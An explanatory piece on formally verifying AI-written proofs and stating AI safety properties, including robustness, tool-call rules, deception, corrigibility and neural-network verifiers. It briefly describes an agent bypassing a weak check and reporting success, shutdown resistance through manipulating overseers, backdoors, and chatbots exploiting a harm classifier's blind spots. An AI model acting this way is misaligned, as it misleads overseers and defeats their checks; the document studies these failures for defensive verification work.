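Lean code can also prove the right theorem by a different argument from the paper it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write a bad proof of this claim in Lean. The proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean therefore verified the claim, but the argument they had submitted is still wrong.

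They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order m by the derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The closest result in the Lean code needs order m + 5, so its bound is weaker. The paper and the code also use different quantities and methods to bound an effect of pressure. The results in the code were evidently strong enough to prove the final theorem, because Lean accepted it.

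These differences arise because the AI revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, and no step in that loop compares the argument with the original. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, but they conclude that the written proof needs ordinary peer review. They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program ever stops and which no algorithm can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prevent people from checking a particular translation.

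How much the differences matter depends on what someone wants from the proof. OpenAI described the code as a formalisation of the "results" in its papers, and a reader who cares only about the main theorem can accept any valid proof of it. A mathematician who wants to reuse the method has to know whether each lemma is right. An engineer who relies on a theorem about a valve needs only the theorem, not a written proof. The engineer's risk is that the requirement was translated incorrectly, and Bastounis and colleagues set that problem aside here by assuming that the theorem's statement is already faithful.

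### Who writes the specification for real software

Two projects from autumn 2026 show how the work divides when AI writes the proofs. Google DeepMind verified part of libsignal, the code library behind the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent writes specifications in Lean under human guidance and other agents then write the proofs. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification, so the proof-writing agents can't get a proof accepted by weakening the specification.

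The theorems are about the machine instructions the processor executes, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They cover the handshake that starts a conversation and the procedure that keeps changing its keys. One property is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become secure again after such a theft.

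The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust: the specifications and a mathematical description of the processor's instructions. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that human experts decided what to prove, that only about 1% of the code went to people for review, and that the process took four weeks.

DeepMind also tested whether its approach would detect real faults. According to Schock, it reintroduced two long-fixed bugs into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is good evidence that the specification rules out those two bugs, but it's a small sample, and the developers knew about both in advance.

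The proofs leave out much of what a Signal user depends on. They cover a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). The proofs also exclude group chats and the phone's operating system. Cryptographic proofs generally assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, which nobody has proved.

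Anthropic and the verification company Theorem took their specifications from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project fuzzes open-source libraries, which means running them on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any cause a crash. Each test needs a harness, a short program that passes the input to the library. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs for 123 of these libraries. *Pre-QED* (2026) explains that nobody wrote a separate specification, because the harness determines what counts as correct behaviour.

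EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 harnesses, that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The theorem is about a mathematical model of a machine with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory, and Linux running a single thread.

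Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs came to 180 million lines. According to *Pre-QED*, a typical proof is about 600,000 lines long and needs essentially no manual review, provided that the models of the processor and of Linux are accurate and that Rocq and its platform work correctly. Trying to prove that the harnesses never fail exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. Anthropic has published many of the proofs and parts of the trusted code, and invited others to check them.

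A guarantee against crashes is much weaker than a guarantee of correct results. A library that ignored its input and returned nothing would never crash. Some harnesses require more, for example that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original, but a "compressor" that leaves every file unchanged would pass that test. *Pre-QED* expresses doubt that harnesses built for fuzzing make good specifications. Still, using them saved Anthropic from writing hundreds of specifications by hand, and because other people had written them for another purpose, nobody could have tailored them to suit the proofs.

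Cryptographers have a third source of specifications, the public standards that define their algorithms. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes translating the published algorithm into a formal specification, translating the SymCrypt library's program into a formal model, and proving that the two match. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that AI-written proofs of this kind cost a few dollars per line of code.

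A pedestrian detector has no published standard and no agreed definition of correctness. It does have a set of labelled images which, like OSS-Fuzz's tests, existed before anyone thought of proving anything. Unlike a test harness, which sets a condition for every input, a labelled image gives the right answer for only one, so it provides no condition that a proof could extend to other images.

### Proofs as a social process

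In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that program verification could never earn the kind of trust that mathematics does. They held that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read, discuss and simplify its proof and use the theorem in their own work, finding mistakes along the way. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and tedious, so people would have to take a machine's verdict on trust.

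They also objected that programs change constantly, and that even a small change could require a new proof. The specifications of real systems, they said, are huge and messy, and nobody believes they are complete. Finally, they argued that proving a program matches its specification is valuable only if people arrived at the two independently, but in practice programmers who find a mismatch adjust one to fit the other.

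Machine checking largely answers the objection about tedium, because a kernel checks the proof so that people don't have to. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would even choose AI-written code with a proof over handwritten code. Kernels have bugs, but they are small programs that many people use and try to break, so they go through something like the social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described. The objection about change is also weaker now that AI can redo a proof in days or weeks, though the computing still costs money.

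The objection about specifications is as strong as ever. Keles points out that people who heard that the seL4 operating-system kernel or the CompCert compiler had been verified assumed the theorems were worth proving. The work was so laborious that researchers staked their reputations on it. Reviewers examined the results closely, and other people built on them and found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than those reviewers can handle. So a social process did develop around verification after all, but proofs that take little effort to produce could now overwhelm it.

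Ensuring that a specification is independent of the program is harder now than it was in 1979. If the same AI model writes the program, the specification and the proof, the same misunderstanding can enter both the program and the specification, and a proof that they agree won't reveal it. SymCrypt's standards and the OSS-Fuzz harnesses avoid this problem because the model didn't write them. DeepMind's specifications depend more on the people who guided and approved them.

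### Testing a specification

People can test a specification much as they test a program. They can't prove that it captures what they want, because what they want is not a formal object. One way to test it is to prove sanity lemmas, which are small theorems that are obviously true if the specification is right. For the sorting program, one lemma might be that the specification allows 1, 2, 3 as the output for 3, 1, 2, and another that it doesn't allow the empty list. To guard against a vacuous theorem, one can look for an example that satisfies all its assumptions. This check would have exposed Kimina's mistake, because no natural number x satisfies 3ˣ = 5.

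A second method is to plant a bug and see whether the specification rules it out. The valve network that always outputs 0 could be the planted bug, and requiring the output to lie between 0 and 1 would not rule it out. DeepMind's test with the two old bugs worked on the same principle. The method only reveals gaps that resemble the bugs someone thought to plant.

When an AI model writes a formal description of a program by reading its code, the description must also be tested against the code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend running both on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. They cite a benchmark in which researchers asked Claude to model the program that keeps copies of the Etcd database in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In the same benchmark, the leading models' descriptions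 scored close to 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the real program.

Human review remains necessary because automated review misses too much. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, language models used as judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications. In another, 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. One encoder passed but worked for only one of its possible settings. A routine for deriving cryptographic keys passed every required proof even though it had two things swapped. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

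Testing the finished program is also worthwhile, even after a proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib. The fuzzing found a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on, which the theorem about zlib did not cover.

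## Which AI safety properties can be stated formally

How hard a specification is to write depends largely on what it has to mention. "The valve never opens past fully open" mentions only a network's numerical inputs and outputs, while "The chatbot never gives harmful advice" mentions people, what they do with the advice, and what counts as harm. Many safety properties lie between these two. They mention time, probability or the movement of information, which somebody has to define before a proof can begin.

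### Inputs and outputs

The output bound proved for the valve network, 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1, has the form that is easiest to state, in which every input in a set X gives an output in a set Y. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias et al., 2025) describes this as the usual form of a safety property for a network.

The best-known example is local robustness. Researchers took it up because a change too small for a person to see can make an image classifier switch labels. Write top(x) for the label that gets the highest score on input x. The network is locally robust at x, for a distance ε, if

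for every x′: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies top(x′) = top(x)

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two images, often measured as the largest change in any single number. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the car's camera gives each of its three million numbers as one of 256 brightness levels, scaled from 0 to 1. Each number can then move by up to two levels either way, so the theorem covers up to 5^3,000,000 images, far too many to test one at a time.

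Monotonicity means that raising a particular input never lowers the output:

for all x, x′ in X: if x′ equals x except for a larger i-th entry, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

If two loan applicants differ only in that one has missed more payments, that applicant's risk score must not be lower. Wurm (2026) reports in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that regulators impose such rules in credit scoring and insurance pricing. The formal rule changes one input and holds the rest fixed, but a real applicant who misses a payment usually has a changed balance too. Whether a function satisfies such a rule can also depend on the number system. The function x/(1 + |x|) never decreases on the real numbers, but Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit computer arithmetic it drops slightly just above x = 15.

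Individual fairness is the idea that similar people should get similar treatment. As a formula, it puts a limit L on how fast the output can change:

for all x, x′: |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

The difficulty is choosing d, the measure of how different two people are. Someone has to decide whether two applicants from different postcodes are alike, and a proof will work equally well if that choice is discriminatory. Counterfactual fairness avoids the measure by requiring that flipping a protected attribute, such as sex, doesn't change the network's decision. But a network that ignores the entry for sex and relies on first names would pass, because flipping that entry doesn't change the name.

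Fairness and monotonicity compare pairs of inputs from anywhere in X, while local robustness concerns only the inputs near a single x. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) points out that local results therefore can't establish the robustness of a whole network. Nor can local robustness be required at every input. If an image labelled "pedestrian" is morphed into one labelled "no pedestrian" in steps smaller than ε, the label has to change at some step, and the network isn't robust there. A global definition therefore needs an exception. One option is to apply the requirement only where the network is confident. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) describes another, an extra output that means "not robust here". A useless network could satisfy these definitions by never being confident or by always giving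 the extra output.

### What local robustness leaves out

Local robustness is limited as a safety property because pixel distance doesn't always match how similar two images look. If a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every pixel changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. This is the largest distance possible, yet the picture looks the same.

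The opposite failure, in which robustness makes a network unsafe, is worse. Suppose two images show speed-limit signs at dusk, one reading 30 and the other 80. In both images the digits have brightness 0.32 and the background 0.30, so an image of a blank sign with brightness 0.31 throughout is within 0.01 of each. A network that is robust at both images for ε = 0.01 must give the blank sign the same label as each of them. It therefore gives the two speed-limit signs the same label and is wrong about at least one.

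The pixel distance between an altered image and the original does not determine whether the correct label stays the same. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) constructs altered versions of a photograph of a rose hip that are all equally far from it in pixel distance. Some of the alterations preserve the correct label and others change it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies networks that give an altered image its original label even though it now shows something else. Classifiers that were robust by pixel distance had a high error rate when compared with the labels people gave the altered images.

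One remedy is to replace pixel distance with a distance that a neural network has learned from human judgements of similarity. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that learned distances match human perception much better than pixel distance does, but that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make them inaccurate too. Training can reduce this weakness, but a theorem that uses a learned distance is still partly about the network that computes it.

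Even with a perfect distance measure, local robustness would not imply that the label is right. A certificate shows that a prediction is stable. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network that is confidently wrong about an image stays confidently wrong throughout the certified region. For example, a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is robust at every x for every ε.

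Researchers therefore usually report robust accuracy, which also counts mistakes:

Acc(f, ε) = probability, for (x, y) drawn from D, that top(x) = y and f is ε-robust at x

D is a distribution of images with correct labels y. In practice D is available only through a finite test set, so the reported robust accuracy combines theorems about stability with human-supplied labels. It also depends heavily on D. If 95% of the images in D have no pedestrian, a network that always outputs "no pedestrian" has a robust accuracy of 95%.

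Local robustness is still useful when an attacker can only add faint noise or a sensor has a known error, because the theorem then rules out a real cause of failure. The property is worth having when people already have other reasons to think the network is accurate.

The absence of a backdoor is another property of inputs and outputs. A backdoor is a planted weakness that makes a network give a label j to images carrying a certain patch. Under Wurm's formula, a network has a backdoor if there is a patch that makes it give label j to every image carrying the patch. A patch that worked on 99% of images would not count, even though it would be useful to an attacker.

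### Behaviour over time

A controller or an agent acts repeatedly, so its safety depends on a sequence of states. Temporal logic adds a few symbols for describing such sequences. G p means that p holds at every step from now on, and F p that it holds at some step. X p means that p holds at the next step, and p U q that p holds until q does. Two common safety requirements then become short formulas:

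G ¬unsafe (the system never enters an unsafe state)

F stopped (the system eventually stops)

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of formal safety properties for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by calling software tools. One example is G(¬authenticated → ¬access), where ¬ means "not". It forbids access to data while the agent is not logged in.

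If the boiler ever exceeds its pressure limit, a recording up to that moment proves that G ¬unsafe is false. No finite recording can disprove F stopped, because the system might still stop after the recording ends. A boiler that shuts down after a thousand years satisfies F stopped, so engineers normally add a deadline. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) defines an agent as not resisting shutdown if it eventually shuts down, and acknowledges that such an agent may resist for a while, even by improperly influencing the decision to shut it down.

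A system that does nothing may satisfy G ¬unsafe ("never unsafe"), so the specification also needs a property such as F task_done ("the task is eventually done"). It must also define "unsafe". If a network controls a boiler valve, the boiler pressure isn't one of the network's outputs, so the specification has to include an environment model that describes how the valve affects the pressure.

Temporal logic is compact, but translating plain English into it is error-prone, as is translating it into Lean. Dantas and colleagues report that one tool based on a language model got 44.4% of its translations right unaided, and 86.1% when a user could resolve ambiguities.

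### Probabilities

Language models choose their words partly at random, so "never" may be too much to ask. Probabilistic temporal logic allows statements such as

P≥0.99 [ G(¬authenticated → ¬access) ]

meaning that the rule holds throughout with probability at least 0.99. The probability has to come from somewhere. The model's own random choices have known probabilities, but what users ask and what sensors read do not, so the specification must state a distribution for them.

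Suppose a valve network fails exactly when the reading x is between 1.9 and 2. If readings are spread evenly from 0 to 2, it fails 5% of the time. On a boiler that runs hot, with readings spread evenly from 1.8 to 2, the same network fails half the time. Neither figure applies if an attacker can choose x.

The probability of failure has to be small relative to how much a system is used. If each conversation with a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, and conversations are independent, the chance of at least one such failure in a million conversations is about 63%.

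### Actions and information

Rules about an agent's actions are among the easier ones to state, because software carries out the agent's tool calls and can record them exactly. "Never call the tool that deletes files" is G ¬call(delete_file). *Soteria* (2026) uses formulas over the whole record of calls, such as this rule for a booking agent:

for every call Cancel(x), there is an earlier call Get(x)

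Formulas that restrict an agent's tool calls don't always capture the effects that the person who wrote them usually cares about. For example, a rule might require an agent to look up a reservation before cancelling it. An agent that looks up the reservation and then cancels it against the customer's wishes still obeys that rule. Similarly, an agent that may not call the deletion tool might delete the same file by running a script.

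Some rules depend on what a message means, such as whether the customer has agreed to a refund. *MENTOR* (2026) uses a language model to label such messages as formal events, then checks the rules against the labels. If the model labels "I suppose so, if there's no other way" as consent, the check passes even if the customer did not consent.

Rules about information are harder. The strictest is non-interference. If each input has a public part and a secret part, then

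for all x, x′: if x and x′ have the same public part, then f(x) = f(x′)

One specification requires that an observer who sees only the output learn nothing about the secret part of the input. Wurm considers this the wrong specification for a trained network. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the output will depend on it at least slightly, and the network will fail the specification even if the dependence is too small to matter. People want the output not to depend appreciably on the secret, but what counts as appreciable depends on the observer. For example, if a secret affects only the sixth decimal place of a credit score, the effect is harmless when the bank rounds scores to whole numbers, but it leaks information when the bank publishes every digit.

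*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker property for agents, called explicit secrecy. Its system labels each piece of data with a list of people who may read it, and blocks any tool call that would send the data to someone not on the list. Explicit secrecy means that if two databases agree on all public data before the agent makes a fixed sequence of tool calls, they also agree on it afterwards.

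Holding the sequence of actions fixed misses leaks through the agent's choice of actions. Suppose an agent reads a confidential test result and sends a prepared public notice only if the result is positive. The notice contains no secret, but anyone who sees it can infer the result. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because full non-interference would practically forbid an agent from using any publicly visible tool after one that might read secrets. Their model also omits leaks through timing and message length.

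Data labels also do not capture everything people mean by privacy. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes leaks in which the agent leaves out the private fact but gives enough context for the recipient to work it out. For example, a message that a colleague is away every Tuesday near a certain clinic might let a friend, but not a stranger, work out the private fact. A formula that ruled out such leaks would have to describe what each recipient already knows.

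### Honesty and deception

A simple definition of honesty is that a system asserts only what it believes. A system that meets this definition can still mislead people by choosing which true things to mention. Using the definition in a proof also requires defining what the system believes.

One approach defines beliefs by behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates a definition of deception that Ward had developed with other colleagues, and illustrates it with a small war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows which it is, and chooses to defend or retreat. The target sees this choice and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points if it is not attacked, plus 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

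Suppose the target attacks only signallers that retreat. A weak signaller gets 1 point if it retreats and 2 if it defends, so it bluffs. The target still does well to leave defenders alone, because nine out of ten are strong. The definition applies to the bluff as follows:

- The target believes that the signaller is strong, because it acts as it would if it had observed this, and would have acted differently if it had observed the opposite.
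- The signaller intends the target not to attack. If the target were certain to hold back anyway, a weak signaller would retreat and get 3 points, so preventing the attack is its reason for bluffing.
- The signaller deceives the target about a claim if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the claim, and the signaller does not believe it.

All three conditions for deception are met when the signaller is weak. Every term is precise, so a program can check a small game by going through all cases, and Sahbane and colleagues wrote such a program.

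As a safety specification, the definition doesn't cover some bad behaviour. It requires the target to end up with a false belief, so a system that lies constantly doesn't count as deceptive if the user never believes it. It also ties belief to action. If the target has no weapons and can't attack regardless of what it learns, then under this definition it has no belief about the signaller's strength, and no bluff can deceive it. Intention is defined relative to an alternative policy, here the honest one, which someone has to supply.

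A stricter rule would forbid any incentive for the signaller to influence the target, but this would also exclude good behaviour. In a second game, the signaller helps by telling the target a number that the target can't see. When Sahbane and colleagues removed the signaller's incentive to influence the target, it had no reason to report the number truthfully, and it learned nothing.

Definitions of deception also differ on whether it requires intention. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains that requiring intention excludes accidental misleading. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) drops the requirement and counts behaviour as deceptive if it causes false beliefs and leads to outcomes that serve the system's objectives. That would include an honest mistake that happened to serve those objectives, such as a wrong storm warning that draws visits to a weather app trained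 to attract them. A person who acts on false medical advice is harmed whether or not the system intended to mislead them, so a hospital might want a specification that also covers accidents, but that specification would no longer be about deception.

It is much harder to say what a language model believes than what an agent in a toy game believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats a model as having a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict its behaviour. Whether a false answer is a lie, a reflex or part of a role the model is playing depends on what it believes about its situation, and researchers have no agreed way to find that out.

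### Accepting correction

People also want AI systems to let their operators change them or switch them off, which researchers call corrigibility. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) compares two informal definitions. In 2015, Soares and colleagues asked for a system that tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it. In 2024, Elliott Thornley asked only that the system shut down when someone presses a button, not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently.

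Thorstad objects to the ban on causing the button to be pressed, because an agent that realises its actions would lead to a catastrophe and urges people to shut it down would violate it. Thorstad also limits the requirement to stated circumstances, because the best response to a shutdown request may vary by situation. This is sensible, but Thorstad is concerned with circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and these are far harder to define than a button.

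Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give a fully formal version. H = 0 means that the human requests shutdown, S = 0 that the system and any helpers it created have shut down, and U is how good the outcome is for the human, with 0 as neutral. They require three things:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If one sets the human's request to "shut down", the system always shuts down.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, continuing has a lower expected U than shutting down. The system must behave so that this remains true.
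- Caution: the expected value of U after a shutdown is at least 0.

It follows that, on average, the system benefits the human or at least does no harm. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, the vigilant human asks for shutdown and the obedient system complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. So the expected value is at least that of always shutting down, which is at least 0 by caution.

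The caution condition closes a loophole. Without it, a system could make itself indispensable, so that shutting it down would be a disaster and a vigilant human would never request it. Carey and Everitt admit that another loophole remains. A system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Letting it continue would still be worthwhile overall, so the human would have no reason to request shutdown, and the system would meet all three conditions. A weaker definition requires only that the system shut down whenever it should. This definition accepts even a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, as long as this produces a shutdown in the right cases.

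The larger problem is specifying U, which represents what is really good for the human. Vigilance and caution both refer to U, and Carey and Everitt point out that anyone who could write it down could build a system to pursue it directly, with much less need for instructions. Even obedience needs a definition of "shut down", which is unclear for a system that runs a power grid or has handed its work to other agents. Dropping U from the definition creates another problem, because a system that accepts every correction may still do more harm than good. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent.

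### Harm and its learned stand-ins

Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a robust definition of harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the environment, and that people would still disagree about borderline cases. Requiring only that the system never give advice it believes to be harmful would still require a formal definition of what the system believes.

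Specific harms are easier to state formally than harm in general. "The car does not hit anyone" can be written in terms of positions and speeds, even though nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. A rule can forbid a DNA synthesiser from making any sequence on a list of known pathogens. Such rules don't cover other ways a car can hurt people, or pathogens missing from the list.

For harm in general, developers can train a classifier on examples that people have marked as harmful or harmless, and use it in the specification. Let g(z) be the classifier's score for a text z, with 0.5 or more meaning "harmful". The specification for a chatbot f is then

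for every x in X: g(f(x)) < 0.5

The claim that a classifier never flags a chatbot's output can be stated formally, because both are fixed functions. Proving it wouldn't show that the output is harmless, since the classifier may miss harmful output.

Suppose the classifier g misses 1% of the harmful texts in its test set. More than 1% of the chatbot's answers could still be harmful, because they are not a random sample from the test set. A chatbot that gave only harmful answers of the kind g misses would satisfy the specification. The theorem guarantees that g accepts every answer, but it doesn't limit the proportion of accepted answers that are harmful. To estimate that proportion, people have to test the chatbot by reading a sample of its answers.

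The gap is likely to grow if developers train the chatbot to get low scores from g, because training then rewards any answer that g accepts, including those it accepts by mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A classifier that wasn't used in the chatbot's training is a safer choice, though the two networks may still share blind spots if they learned from similar data.

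The main properties compare as follows:

| Property | What someone has to define | Can it be stated now? | What the statement leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output bound | Sets of inputs and outputs | Yes | Whether an output within the bound is right |
| Local robustness | An input, a distance and ε | Yes | Whether the label is correct; changes in appearance that the distance doesn't track |
| Monotonicity | Which inputs should raise the output | Yes | Inputs that change together |
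| Individual fairness | How similar two people are | Yes, once someone chooses a measure | Whether the measure is itself fair |
| Never enters an unsafe state | Unsafe states and an environment model | Yes, for well-understood systems | Whether the system does anything useful |
| Eventually stops | "Stopped", and preferably a deadline | Yes | What the system does before it stops |
| Probability of failure below a limit | A distribution of inputs | Yes | Other distributions, and attackers who choose inputs |
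| Never calls a forbidden tool | A complete record of tool calls | Yes | The same effect by other means |
| Private data never reaches a public output | Labels for data, and what observers can see | Yes for direct transfers | Deductions from context, timing or the choice of action |
| No deception | Belief, intention and an honest alternative | Only in small models | Lies that nobody believes |
| Accepts correction | Shutdown, and what is good for the human | Only in idealised models | Manipulation that comes with large benefits |
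| Never causes harm | Harm, and an environment model that includes people | Only for narrow kinds of harm | With a classifier as stand-in, every harm that it misses |

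## How a property of a trained network is proved

Once someone has written a property as a formula, a program called a network verifier can try to prove it. The verifier takes the trained network, the set of allowed inputs and the property. It then proves that the property holds for every allowed input, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

The nonlinear functions make a network hard to reason about, and verifiers differ mainly in how they deal with them. A network with two ReLUs is enough to show the main methods. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and it computes

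h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is y ≤ 1. A person can see that it is true, because y is the distance between x₁ and x₂. A verifier needs a method that also works on networks too large for anyone to understand by inspection.

### Bounds on the output

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which replaces each number with a range and calculates the ranges layer by layer. Here x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ each lie between −1 and 1. After the ReLUs, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove y ≤ 1, because separate ranges for h₁ and h₂ don't capture that both depend on the same inputs. The ranges allow h₁ and h₂ to both be 1, although x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive.

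Linear bound propagation keeps that information. Write z for x₁ − x₂. As z goes from −1 to 1, the graph of ReLU(z) stays on or below the straight line that joins its two ends, so h₁ ≤ (z + 1)/2. In the same way, h₂ ≤ (1 − z)/2. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (1 − z)/2 = 1

and the property is proved.

In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output and replaces each ReLU with a straight line above or below it, until only a linear expression in the inputs is left. The largest value of this expression is easy to find, because it occurs with each input at one end of its range. CROWN, published in 2018, works this way. Its successor α-CROWN also uses gradient ascent to search for good slopes for the lines. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU graph, so h₁ ≥ αz and h₂ ≥ −βz for any slopes α and β in that range, and therefore y ≥ (α − β)z.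 Equal slopes give y ≥ 0, the best possible lower bound, while α = 1 and β = 0 give only y ≥ −1.

Interval and linear bounds are both sound, at least in exact arithmetic, because every step allows for all the outputs that can occur. Neither is complete. The valve network from the boiler example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), never exceeds 1. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 2. The line above the first ReLU is 2(x + 1)/3, and the lines below the second have the form β(x − 1). The best choice, β = 2/3, proves only that f(x) ≤ 4/3. A verifier with no other method would have to return "unknown" when checking whether f(x) ≤ 1.

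### Splitting into cases

A verifier can work case by case, as the earlier proof about the valve network did. If it treats x ≥ 1 and x < 1 separately, the second ReLU is linear in each case, and f(x) ≤ 1 follows.

Splitting also makes the interval method work for the two-input network. If z is at least 0, then h₂ = 0 and h₁ is at most 1. If z is negative, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ is at most 1. In both cases, y ≤ 1.

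Branch and bound turns this into a general procedure, which Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe roughly as follows:

1. Calculate a bound for the whole problem. If it proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, choose a ReLU and split the problem in two, one part where the ReLU's input is at least zero and one where it is negative.
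3. Calculate a bound for each part, and keep splitting the parts that remain unproved.

Once the verifier has fixed the sign of every ReLU's input, each ReLU is linear. Linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear equations and inequalities, can then settle that part exactly. Branch and bound with this last step is therefore complete for ReLU networks, though it may take too long to be practical.

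Splitting usually tightens the bounds, but not always, because a method such as α-CROWN chooses new slopes for each part. Ren and colleagues found that the bound stayed the same or improved in at least 96% of steps. They therefore split on several ReLUs at once, skipping the intermediate steps, which cut the average time by 17–30% on 500 test problems.

A verifier can also split the input ranges. Halving the ranges of x₁ and x₂ gives four smaller squares, and interval bounds prove y ≤ 1 on each. This works well for networks with few inputs, but the car's camera supplies three million, and halving every range would produce 2^3,000,000 boxes.

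### Looking for a contradiction

A constraint solver starts from the assumption that a counterexample exists and searches until it finds one or derives a contradiction. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method for linear programming to handle ReLUs.

Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output. In the example, the inputs are z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁, the outputs are h₁ and h₂, and the solver looks for values with y > 1. It lets a ReLU's two variables disagree for a while, for example z₁ = 0 and h₁ = 1.1, and then changes one of them to repair the mismatch. A repair can break another constraint, so the process repeats. Meanwhile the solver narrows the range of each variable, and here that is enough:

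- z₂ is at most 1, so h₂ is at most 1. For y to exceed 1, h₁ must be positive, and a ReLU has a positive output only if its input is positive. So z₁ > 0.
- The same reasoning with the two ReLUs exchanged gives z₂ > 0.
- But z₁ + z₂ = 0, so they can't both be positive. No counterexample exists, and y ≤ 1.

Reluplex splits on a ReLU only when repairs and narrowing don't settle the question, which is its advantage over simply listing the cases. Katz and colleagues report that many ReLUs never mattered to the search, which made the space of cases at least ten times smaller. Like branch and bound, Reluplex is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

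Researchers tested the verifier Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier specialised tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. The networks take as input the speed and course of the aircraft and of an intruder, and output advice on whether to turn. One property Reluplex proved is that a network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away.

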